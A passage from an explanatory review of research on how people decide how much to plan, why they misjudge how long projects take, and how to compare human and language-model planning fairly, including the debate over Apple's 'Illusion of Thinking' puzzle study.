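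Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit. They treated the quick evaluation of each of five moves as uncertain and averaged the benefit over the values that a deeper search might reveal. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even when the first choice turned out to be right, players took longer if it had been reasonable to doubt it.

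However, the researchers calculated the uncertainty about each move from the difference between its shallow and deep evaluations, which assumes that players know roughly how wrong a first impression is likely to be. Positions where thinking longer helps a lot may also be complicated in other ways that slow players down. The results are therefore better evidence that people spend time where it helps than that they estimate the benefit this way.

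*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) describes a related pattern among online players rated 2000 or higher in fast games. They took longest when the best move was better than the alternatives by about a tenth of a pawn. A larger gap presumably makes the best move easier to recognise. A tenth of a pawn is a tiny advantage, so some of this time may be wasted, unless the players need it to find out how close the moves are.

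Most studies of this kind assume some penalty for time spent thinking, but Russek and colleagues measured it by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Losing ten seconds matters little to a player with several minutes left but a great deal to one who is about to run out. They then calculated the longest time worth spending for a given benefit. That limit rises more and more slowly as the benefit grows, and the time players actually took followed the same pattern.

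This calculation implies that players should speed up steadily as their time runs down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that players have usually decided on their opening moves in advance, so they gain less by thinking about them. If so, players save their searching for positions where they have no suitable plan in memory.

### Planning less in an unpredictable world

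A plan is also worth less if events are likely to upset it. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, tested whether people plan less in such conditions. Players moved down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest was labelled with a number from 1 to 9, normally the number of points inside.

Three experiments, with 100 people each, made the game unpredictable in different ways. In one, some chests held a random number of points whatever their label. In another, the chests further down could change their values after each move. In the third, the game sometimes reversed the player's choice, so pressing left led right. In all three, people spent less time on their first choice as the game became less predictable.

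The value of computation implies this, at least at the extremes, where planning can't help because every label is meaningless or the game reverses half of all choices. The time before the first choice also fell steadily between the extremes, though it is only an indirect measure of planning.

Lei and colleagues also compared models of how people chose. In the best models, people looked ahead a limited distance and treated the world as if it were predictable, instead of averaging over everything that could happen. As the game became less predictable, people responded less to differences in value, but they didn't look fewer steps ahead. By contrast, hurried students in the experiment by Keramati and colleagues seemed to plan less deeply.

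Ignoring uncertainty does no harm in the first experiment. If half the chests are random, a label of 9 is worth 7 points on average and a label of 1 is worth 3, so the difference shrinks but the best route stays the same. In the third experiment, ignoring uncertainty can lead people to choose the worse branch. Suppose one branch leads to a choice between 9 points and 1, and the other to a choice between 7 and 7. If the game reverses 37.5% of choices, the first branch is worth 6 on average and the second 7, but someone who ignores the risk will aim for the 9. So people seem better at judging when planning is worth the effort than at including uncertainty in their plans.

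### Leaving out parts of the problem

People can also simplify a problem before they search it. Someone crossing a living room needs to think about the coffee table in the way but not about the bookcase behind them. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call such a simplified picture a "construal". It contains only some of the causes and effects in the real situation.

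The best construal has the highest value by this measure:

*value of a construal = usefulness of the resulting plan in the real situation − number of causes and effects included*

A plan based on a simplified picture of a room still has to work in the real room. Someone who thinks about pulling the coffee table aside but forgets the couch may back into the couch. The couch is worth including in the picture if remembering it prevents enough trouble to justify the effort.

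To test this, Ho and colleagues had people move a dot through mazes with seven obstacles each. Their model subtracted one point for each step and one for each obstacle included in the construal. For example, a person who considers only two obstacles and finds a 15-step route gets a total of −17. Including a third obstacle that doesn't affect the route lowers the total to −18. Leaving out an obstacle that blocks the route is much worse, because the person then plans a route through it.

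In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included. The same was true when the obstacles disappeared before people began to move, which meant they had to plan the whole route first.

To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, for example because they blocked an alternative. They asked people how aware they had been of the obstacles, and also showed them two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted which obstacles people remembered, including distant ones that mattered for choosing the route.

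Two other groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One looked at them as patterns, for as long as the original participants had spent before moving. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the original participants' routes. Neither looking nor moving fully explained what the planners remembered. In another version of the experiment, people had to move the mouse over obstacles to see them, and they were more likely to look at those in the model's construal.

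People might instead search the full maze and remember the obstacles they come across. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors, including some based on search. Their model was among the two best on all nine measures, so memory for the obstacles is unlikely to be only a by-product of those kinds of search. But simplifying and searching probably happen together, and a later version of the model lets the planner change the construal during planning.

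These results complicate the sceptics' demand that a planner reason from a model of the actions, because people's models leave things out. Someone who backs into the couch may still have been using a model that omitted the couch.

### Dividing a problem into parts

Another way to simplify a problem is to divide it. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two ideas about where people divide problems. One is that they group closely connected situations, such as the rooms on one floor of a building. The other is that they choose subgoals that save the most planning effort for the least loss in plan quality.

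When parts of a problem are alike, one plan may work for all of them. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to find hidden exits in mazes built from repeated units. People tended to search one unit after another, even when moving between units would have been quicker on average. The researchers' model, which plans how to search each kind of unit once and then reuses that plan, predicted people's routes better than models that ignored the repetition. But nobody earned more for finding the exits quickly, so people may have had little reason to look for a better method.

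Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe the "successor representation", which lets a planner skip steps by remembering which situations tend to follow each situation and how often. A commuter who knows that the train home goes through the central station can see that a new bakery there will be convenient, without imagining the journey stop by stop. This is more flexible than remembering only that the train is a good choice, but the stored predictions will be wrong if the train takes a new route. Dividing a task into parts falls between this method and simulating every step.

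The experiments on mazes and webs used small problems. In *Characterizing Human Planning on Large, Real-World Conceptual Networks*, Lan and Mattar studied a much larger one, a game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by following links. Their data came from over 75,000 games on a reduced version of Wikipedia with about 4,600 articles and 120,000 links. Players reached the target in around 50,000 of those games.

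Players going from "Asteroid" to "Viking" often went through broad articles such as "Earth" or "Europe", even though shorter routes existed. Players generally headed first for articles with many links, then for articles close in meaning to the target. They also stayed within one subject more than we would expect from the links alone, which can make them miss a shortcut. For example, someone looking for "Radium" may search only science articles and never think of going through "Poland" and "Marie Curie".

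Lan and Mattar explain this with a program that groups closely linked articles into regions, plans a route from region to region, and then searches for a path within each one. A traveller from London to Athens might similarly choose which countries to cross before looking up any trains. Like people, the program has imperfect information about the links, considers only promising articles, and sometimes stops searching early.

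The researchers compared the program with regions to three others on 100 problems solvable in three clicks. One searched without regions, one searched without using meaning or the number of links, and one moved to whichever linked article looked best, without searching. The program with regions reached the target within ten steps most often and needed the least search per move. It was also the only one whose results predicted which problems people found hard, and it reproduced their habit of using well-connected articles first and meaning later.

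This is good evidence against a flat search of all the articles, but weaker evidence that players plan a route between regions before they set off. The program that didn't search used the same mixture of cues throughout the game, and Lan and Mattar didn't test a simple rule that switches cues partway through, such as "find a well-connected page, then follow the meaning". Such a rule might produce much of the human pattern without any planned route.

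### Choosing the cost to fit the choice

An obvious worry about resource-rational explanations is that they can be made to fit almost any behaviour. If a traveller checks the bridge, researchers can say that checking cost them less than 2.5 points, and if the traveller doesn't check, that it would have cost more. As long as researchers can choose the cost after seeing what people do, neither choice counts against the theory.

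This worry grows when a model includes several kinds of mental effort. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso investigates how planning that looks poor may be optimal given the effort it takes a particular person, such as extra effort to look further into the future. A model with several such kinds of effort explained people's clicks better than simpler models. People may well differ in this way, but an added kind of effort can also be a label for whatever the simpler model failed to explain. The preference for forward order in the click experiments has a similar problem, because the researchers inferred it from behaviour and had no independent measure of how much effort it takes to think backwards.

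The simpler models have a good defense, because adjusting a single cost can justify almost any amount of clicking but not any order of clicks. Callaway's optimal model had one adjustable cost, apart from settings for random error, and the researchers tested it on rounds they hadn't used to fit it. Moving the large values from the start of the routes to the end changed the predicted order of clicks, and people's order changed with it. If people had kept using best-first search everywhere, no choice of cost would have made the prediction correct.

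Costs that researchers measure or control are more convincing still. Russek and colleagues calculated the cost of time in chess from wins and losses, without using thinking times. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* reports an experiment in which people left unlikely events out of their plans and had to replan when one occurred. The researchers varied the cost of replanning, and when it was high, people planned less deeply at the start, which limited the overall cost of planning.

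### How people could afford to plan their planning

The other objection is that working out the optimal amount of thought takes a lot of thought. To find the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues tried all 128 combinations of obstacles and solved the simplified maze for each one. A person would use less effort solving the full maze once. The problem is larger in the click experiments, where a player could be in any of more than four billion states of knowledge. Deciding how much to think would presumably also require deciding how much to think about that decision, and so on.

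The usual reply is that the theory describes what good thinking achieves, not how people achieve it. Russek and colleagues say that players needn't work out whether more thinking is worthwhile, and that simpler rules could lead to similar behaviour. This answers the objection, but the theory is incomplete until someone finds those rules.

The simplest candidate rule is to examine whatever would help most if one had to choose immediately afterwards. This rule never starts checking the two-stretch road, and in the click experiments it did badly at both earning points and predicting what people did. A better candidate is to follow the most promising route and stop when it is far enough ahead of the next. When large values could be anywhere on the five-step routes, a model of this kind predicted what people did better than the optimal model.

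Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, study a planner who has to decide what to examine before seeing any results. They find that it's usually best to consider only about two options at each step and look far ahead. Looking broadly at the first few steps is better when good outcomes are rare and the planner can examine very little, but even then the advantage is small. Their method also greatly reduces the computation needed to compare policies. For ten options at each of eight steps, the work grows roughly with 10 × 8², or 640, instead of with the 100 million possible sequences.

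*Rational decisions in multi-step environments with few rollouts* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A rollout is one imagined run into the future, and the paper's theory implies that many short rollouts are better than a few long ones when resources are limited. The two theories make different assumptions about what the planner can examine and how much effort that takes. They show that a way of planning can be called optimal only once the planner's limits are specified. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows the best way to search with limited memory, though limited memory may be a more realistic constraint than a fixed amount of effort per thought.

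People probably learn their rules from experience. Researchers who went through the click data by hand identified 79 strategies. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a program that finds and describes such strategies automatically, and the four it described covered about half of the relevant cases. This suggests that much of what people do follows a few common rules, with many variations.

A learned rule would also end the regress, because a player who has found that it helps to check the ends of the routes first can do so in the next round without working out why. The player retrieves the rule from memory, like a stored value, but uses it to guide thinking instead of acting. The rule doesn't contain a route, so the player still has to search for one. In the click experiments, people adapted within a few dozen rounds, and nobody has yet explained how they learned so quickly. A language model could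 in principle learn such rules too, but that doesn't show how well current models decide how much to reason.

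## Why people misjudge how their plans will go

People can pick up a good search rule within a few dozen rounds of a clicking game, but they seem to learn much less from experience about how long their own projects will take. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noted in *Intuitive Prediction* that scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many earlier schedules. They called this the *planning fallacy*, which means expecting one's own project to go better or faster than similar past projects did. Underestimating a job unlike any before it is a mistake but not the planning fallacy, because there were no similar projects to learn from.

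### The inside view and the outside view

A builder who has to say when a house will be ready can add up the time for the foundations, walls and roof. This is the *inside view*, which considers only the project itself. Or the builder can find out how long similar houses took, which is the *outside view*. Kahneman and Tversky, who called these the "internal" and "external" approaches, blamed the planning fallacy on people's tendency to take the inside view.

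People who take the inside view predict completion dates that are too early, because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each unlikely enough that they leave it out. If ten independent problems, such as a strike or a late delivery, each have a 5% chance of delaying the house, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A builder who takes the outside view doesn't have to predict these problems, because the completion times of earlier houses already include such delays.

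Adding extra time to a plan usually isn't enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate. Changing the question may work better. People asked what a new product will cost tend to add up its parts. They are more likely to think of earlier overruns if asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget.

### Late theses and unfixed bicycles

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it, to measure the bias. The students gave a best guess, and also said when they would finish if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as poorly as possible.

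| | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date, when nearly all should have if it were a true worst case. Still, students who expected to take longer than others usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between their best guesses and the actual times.

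Smaller tasks ran late too. Another 104 students chose things they meant to do within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, the schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the other tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been more than two-thirds sure of meeting their predictions but did so only about 40% of the time. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to make a good impression doesn't explain the bias.

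### What people think about when they forecast

In a third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about the work going to plan, 3% were about what might go wrong, and only 7% were about past experiences, most of them successes.

People thinking aloud don't mention everything that affects their forecasts. The students seldom mentioned their deadlines, but their predictions closely followed them. Past experience might also have influenced their predictions without being mentioned.

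The fourth study therefore changed what students thought about before predicting. It gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen, based on their past experience.

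| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past made no clear difference. These students had just described the relevant cases and still set them aside, whereas students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments often failed to think of a helpful story. One reason may be that people blame their delays on temporary, specific causes. In the third study, students did this more for their own lateness than for a friend's. Someone who blames last month's late essay on a visit from relatives has no reason to expect the next one to be late.

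When students connected their past experience to the current assignment, their predictions were no longer too optimistic overall. Individual predictions didn't become more accurate, however, because more students now finished earlier than they predicted. Relying directly on past finishing times would also have misled them. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, which would have been a much too pessimistic prediction for this assignment.

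### Imagining the worst

If people are too optimistic because they imagine only success, asking them to imagine failure might help. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing an assignment, and then to predict when they would really finish. The realistic scenarios were much more like the best-case ones than the worst-case ones.

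In their worst-case scenarios, students finished an average of 0.7 days after the deadline. But the same students then predicted they would actually finish 1.4 days before it, which was about what the other groups predicted. On average, students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and 20% missed it, though none had predicted they would. In later experiments, writing several scenarios didn't help, and neither did writing the pessimistic one first.

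People might ignore worst cases because they seem far-fetched. To test this, researchers asked 98 students to write an optimistic or pessimistic scenario about completing their tax returns, and told them to make it plausible or implausible. Students predicted an earlier finish after writing a plausible optimistic scenario than after an implausible one. Making a pessimistic scenario plausible had no clear effect on when they expected to finish.

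Another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. Those who read an optimistic scenario predicted a finish about 22 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted about six days before. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome any obstacles.

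Another reading of this result is that the writers were right not to change their predictions much, and the readers overreacted. The experimenters had decided who would write a pessimistic scenario, so writing one was no evidence that a person's tax return would be late. Yet readers of pessimistic scenarios predicted that the writers would finish six days before the deadline, when the writers finished about 13 days before it. So although the experiments are good evidence that imagining problems doesn't cure optimism, they are weaker evidence that wishful thinking causes it.

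They also help to explain the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, in which the successful instructions combined past experience with a less hopeful scenario. The instructions probably worked because of the past experience, since a less hopeful scenario does so little on its own.

### Faulty memory, wishful thinking and deliberate underestimates

In 2005 the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. If so, people with no memory of a task should not underestimate how long it will take, and there is some evidence of this. Students who had never folded origami rabbits typically predicted that folding three would take 20 minutes, but it took them 11. Students who had just folded three typically thought it had taken 10 minutes, when it had taken 13.5.

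Roy and Christenfeld (2008) found in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* that the error also depends on how long a task is. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate the duration of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Wishful thinking can't easily explain the overestimates, since it shouldn't make a short task seem longer.

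Correcting people's memories also helps. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had really taken on a similar task before they predicted how long the next one would take. In another experiment, they told people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades how long a task took others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three of the paper's experiments. In the study by Buehler and colleagues, by contrast, people who relied on their own recollections became less biased but no more accurate.

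However, faulty memory doesn't explain the late theses, because few of the students can have written one before. Nor does it explain the computer assignment, where students remembered finishing past assignments close to their deadlines but still expected to finish this one much earlier. The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Folding rabbits takes one uninterrupted session, but when a student submits a thesis also depends on when they start and what else comes up. People may both misremember how long they worked and ignore how often they were interrupted.

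*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* explains the bias by motivation. People enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and this pleasure can outweigh the average harm from planning badly. The model implies that the bias should shrink when people are paid to predict accurately and grow when they are paid to finish quickly, and earlier experiments had found both effects. But a reward for accuracy might also encourage people to think about past projects, so the first effect doesn't rule out neglect of past projects as a cause. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that people often underestimate even when they are penalised for it.

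Planners of large public projects may also know that their figures are too low. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* distinguishes optimism bias, an honest error, from "strategic misrepresentation", a political problem. The Sydney Opera House was originally supposed to open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Its promoters may have been optimistic, or they may have understated the cost to get the project approved, and we can't tell which from the size of the overrun. But deliberate underestimation can't explain why students are late fixing their bicycles, since they didn't need anyone's approval.

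Observers tend to overestimate how long other people will take. In a fifth study by Buehler and colleagues, students doing the computer assignment predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8, while students observing them predicted 8.5. Nearly half the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of those doing the work. The difference fits both explanations, neglect of past cases and wishful thinking, because observers have no plan of their own to focus on and nothing to gain from an early finish.

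### Forecasting from similar projects

*Reference-class forecasting* is a way of making people take the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an early version with five steps, and used an editor predicting a new book's sales as their example:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past cases, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Find out how those cases turned out. Here, the books sold 4,000 copies on average.
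3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case, say 12,000 copies.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict results, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). An editor who can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time scores 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.
5. Move the estimate towards the average, further if it predicts results poorly.

*corrected estimate = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies*

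This formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it only partly corrects optimism that everyone shares. In the thesis study, best guesses averaged 33.9 days and actual times averaged 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77 between them. The formula would raise the average guess to 38.9 days, still more than two weeks too early.

Planners of large projects deal with this by looking at how far past projects exceeded their estimates. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) includes the schedules of 340 completed roads. Half overran by 11% or less, and 80% by 57% or less. If a similar new road is planned to take 48 months, it has about an even chance of opening within 53 months and an 80% chance within 75. The planner then chooses a date based on how much risk of delay is acceptable.

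A minority of projects that go badly wrong can matter more than the typical result. Among 5,303 computing projects in the same data, the median cost overrun was zero, but the average was 42%, even without the most extreme 5% at each end.

The cost figures compare the final cost with an estimate that leaves out any money set aside for risks. The median road cost 16% more than this estimate, but planners often set aside about 10%, so they had often budgeted for part of the overrun.

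When Kahneman and Tversky proposed their procedure, they said that nobody had tested it systematically. The evidence since then is fairly encouraging. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with the most common traditional ones on data from real projects, and it did best for both cost and time. The UK government review lists further successes, including a study of 420 building projects in Turkey. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the review, has an interest in the method because it keeps the main database for such forecasts. It acknowledges that the method beats others only when there are enough similar past projects, and suggests that 20 to 30 will do. It also expects the best forecasts to come from combining the outside view with a detailed estimate of the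 project itself.

There is less evidence about personal projects. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) found that people who believed they usually finished late were no less optimistic about their current project. Guiding people through reference-class forecasting made their predictions less biased in three of four studies.

The method can't easily stop deliberate underestimation. If promoters know that officials will add 16% to their figure, they can submit a lower one.

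### Remembered cases and imagined plans

The planning fallacy complicates the idea that people mostly rely on memory. When they forecast a project, they imagine an idealised plan and ignore the cases they remember, even when those cases would help. CHEF, the recipe program, checks its past failures before it does anything else, but people seem to need detailed instructions to do the same. They also imagine too few outcomes. People judging an unfamiliar game seem to imagine several rounds with different results, but when forecasting a project they usually imagine only one version, in which everything goes well.

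Still, the imagined plan may come from memory. A script for writing an essay contains the usual steps, such as reading, drafting and typing, but not a computer crash. A student who recalls this script would get an idealised plan without working one out. The think-aloud studies recorded what students thought about, but not whether they worked out the steps or remembered them.

Forecasting how long a plan will take is also different from making one that works, since a plan can be correct however long it takes. Of the 37 thesis students, 33 finished within two semesters, so they must have found a workable way to write a thesis, even though their predictions were off by about three weeks on average. People can also forecast without planning. An official with records of other roads can estimate when a new one will open without knowing how anyone intends to build it.

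A simplified picture of a problem can be good enough for planning and still produce a bad forecast. Players who ignored the random chests in Lei and colleagues' game could still find the best route, but they would overestimate how many points it would earn them.

When time is limited, though, a bad forecast can ruin the plan. If a shopper expects four errands to take two hours and they take three, the supermarket may have closed. According to Buehler and colleagues, people who plan errands in an imaginary town typically overestimate how many they can fit in, and keep doing so after repeated feedback that they were wrong.

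## Fair tests of planning in people and language models

A shopper who plans four errands and finishes only three has planned badly, but nobody would conclude that they can't plan. Researchers have often concluded from language models' failed plans that the models can't plan. They may be right, but a failed plan supports that conclusion only if the test gave the model a fair chance, and a comparison with people is fair only if both faced similar conditions.

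### Knowing how and doing it

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in 1965 to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", so this is a failure of performance. Listeners who get lost in sentences with several clauses packed inside one another also fail in performance, because they know the grammar but run out of memory. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks competence.

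Firestone, a psychologist, argues that researchers should test machines as carefully as psychologists test infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, so they did expect objects to fall. A better test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language while he lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their inability to speak.

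Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs look through a simulated retina, the changes that fooled them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. One program labelled a pattern of black and white bars "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with such programs more often than chance would predict.
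- Give each the version of the task that suits it. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but fail abruptly once the piece gets too small. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had picked pieces that suited people. With pieces that suited the programs, they failed abruptly too.

Some differences remain after all three adjustments. For example, nine image programs did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. None of the adjustments explains that result, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference.

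### Practised people and unpractised models

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an unfair test of language models. An English verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "the keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

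*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences. The original comparison might therefore have had a different result if the people had been as unprepared as the models.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers tend to apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. In their view, researchers readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of ability, as when a student cheats, but seldom that a bad score hides an ability, as when a student panics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both reading human tendencies into a model too easily and holding it to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

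### Which excuses count

If a model's defenders can blame every failure on the test, no result could show that the model lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a standard that avoids this problem. A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if there is no equally good explanation on which it has the ability. A good explanation should identify a particular obstacle, such as having no room for notes, and predict that the model will do better without it. If researchers remove the obstacle and the model still fails, as Nim did, its defenders can no longer blame that obstacle.

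The linguist Roni Katzir has a different objection. People often recover from a grammatical mistake if they get more time, which suggests that they had the knowledge all along. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir as saying that for language models, "further time and resources are of no use". This difference between people and models is now less clear, because reasoning models often do better when they can write more before answering, as Millière and Rathkopf note.

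Linguists can treat limited memory as something that hides a speaker's knowledge of grammar, but it is harder to excuse in planning, because keeping track of where actions lead is part of planning. With unlimited memory and time, anyone who knows the rules of a puzzle could solve it by exhaustive search, so excusing every lapse of memory would make them all perfect planners. Millière and Rathkopf excuse only demands that are conceptually separate from the ability being tested. By that standard, a test of planning can reasonably excuse failures caused by having to type out hundreds of moves, but it is doubtful whether it should excuse losing track of the disks.

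### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
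| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n | Completely by 30 blocks |

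The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with counterparts that answer without a long reasoning trace. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, regardless of length.

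On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, while R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and broke down at nine.

The reasoning traces at first got longer as the puzzles grew. Near the size where a model began to fail, its traces became shorter, although it usually had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. But spending less effort on a problem isn't always a mistake. In the treasure-chest game studied by Lei and colleagues, people also spent less time on their first choice when planning was less likely to pay off.

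The researchers then put a solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The Checker Jumping result supports this less than it seems to, because the method was to try each legal move in turn and go back after a dead end, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi prompt did contain the standard recursive method, but the models probably knew it already, and reminding them of it wouldn't help if their difficulty lay in carrying it out.

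### Checking the replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argues that the models ran out of room or stopped to save it. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so:

*tokens needed to list the moves ≈ 10 × (2^n − 1)*

That makes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks but does not explain failure at eight. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have used up the limit at six or seven disks. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically comes around move 40 or 50. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the study.

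Some models stop listing moves on purpose. Lawsen quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program that marks this wrong can't distinguish a model that stopped on purpose from one that couldn't finish. This is a flaw in the scoring, but it doesn't explain illegal moves near the start of a list.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that long lists of moves do not fully explain the failures. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth without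 breaking any rules or ever finishing.

The complaint about River Crossing is right. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, but the original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted the models' answers to these as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and reply that most models had already failed with three, which is solvable. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a boat for two in the retest, which used only solvable puzzles. It also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four pairs in a boat for three, and even more trouble with five.

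The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of moves in this puzzle is a poor guide to how much planning it takes. With a four-seat boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. This takes 2 × 100 − 3, or 197, crossings, but no looking ahead, because every actor stays with their own agent throughout. A three-seat boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check who ends up with whom.

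Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, because listing its 32,767 moves would have been impossible within the limit. The models nearly always wrote a correct program, although Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard solutions are probably in the training data, and that a teacher testing a student's understanding of integration wouldn't let the student use software. Since a model could retrieve the program, writing it isn't good evidence of planning. But it does show that the models have a method that works for any number of disks.

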